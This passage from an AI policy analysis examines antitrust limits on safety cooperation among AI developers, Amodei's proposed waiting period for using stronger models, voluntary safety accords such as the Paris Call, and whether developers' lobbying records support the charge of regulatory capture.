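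An agreement between AI developers to limit competition might be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. That ruling would count against a developer that argued racing makes AI unsafe. The developer could try to distinguish a narrow agreement on testing from a general limit on output, and courts have been more tolerant of joint safety standards.

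As in the disclosure game, each company wants some assurance about its rivals before it acts. A direct agreement would be the easiest way to get that assurance, but also the riskiest legally. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

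Antitrust guidance would probably be enough to let companies share news of jailbreaks or agree on test methods. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. A joint pause is harder because it restricts what the companies sell, but they can lobby together for a law that imposes a pause. The Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to government since the 1960s, even when the petitioners would profit from the result.

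### Rules and pledges that developers help to write

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

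The waiting period would be a substantial sacrifice for a leading company. If a laboratory produces a new generation of models every six months, a 75-day wait would stretch each cycle to about eight and a half months and cut its pace by almost 30%. Anthropic would give up less under the other proposals, because it already publishes risk reports and gives outside evaluators some access.

The White House prefers voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The six companies later agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should measure. Each company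 hires its own auditor, as bond issuers hire their own rating agencies.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, has no deadlines. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no common limit on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the American document, while Google and Meta signed only the American one.

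Companies' safety pledges have some legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission has long treated a broken privacy promise as deception, and state attorneys general can make the same argument about safety. It would be fairly easy to enforce a promise to hire an auditor by a certain date this way, but nearly impossible to enforce a promise to test "where appropriate".

### The charge of regulatory capture

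Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks repeated his accusation of "regulatory capture" against Amodei's November plan. If he is right, we should expect leading developers to back rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves.

Federal lobbying records show how much companies spend and which bills they discussed, but companies don't have to say which side they took. Their letters and public positions are therefore a more useful test of their safety statements. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024.

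| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | Raised objections | Its trade groups objected |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| Federal override of state AI laws (2025) | Opposed a ten-year ban on state rules | Asked for an override | Lobbied for the ban, according to press reports |

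Regulatory capture does not explain SB 53 very well. The law's main duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million, so they spare start-ups. The law would also bind Anthropic, its most prominent supporter among developers. But it required little new from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework and system cards. Large rivals that published less had to do more, so the law may have raised their costs a little relative to Anthropic's.

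Anthropic was more cautious when a bill went beyond its existing practice. It asked California's legislators to remove parts of SB 1047 that would have let the state act before any harm occurred, and gave qualified support only after they weakened the bill. Its November 2026 plan would let the government block training in advance, which is much closer to the powers it had resisted. The change could be explained by fear of competitors, or by two years of more capable models and a summer of break-ins.

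OpenAI's record looks more like support for regulation in general, but not for specific rules, than like regulatory capture. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing powerful models. The next month Time reported, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, that the company had urged European officials not to class its general-purpose systems as high-risk. In 2025 it asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European code or a federal testing agreement, which would have reduced OpenAI's own duties without adding to anyone else's.

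The AI industry's political donations are also split over regulation. OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that targeted Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. If the industry were using regulation to shut out competitors, its two leading firms would have little reason to finance opposite sides.

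Small developers have more reason for suspicion when a proposal has no size threshold. According to Newsroom America, California's November recommendations would apply independent oversight and basic safety standards to all AI developers, and a start-up would find an audit harder to afford than OpenAI would. The panel also suggested funding public computing through a surcharge on auditors' fees, which would add to the cost of an audit unless legislators exempted smaller firms.
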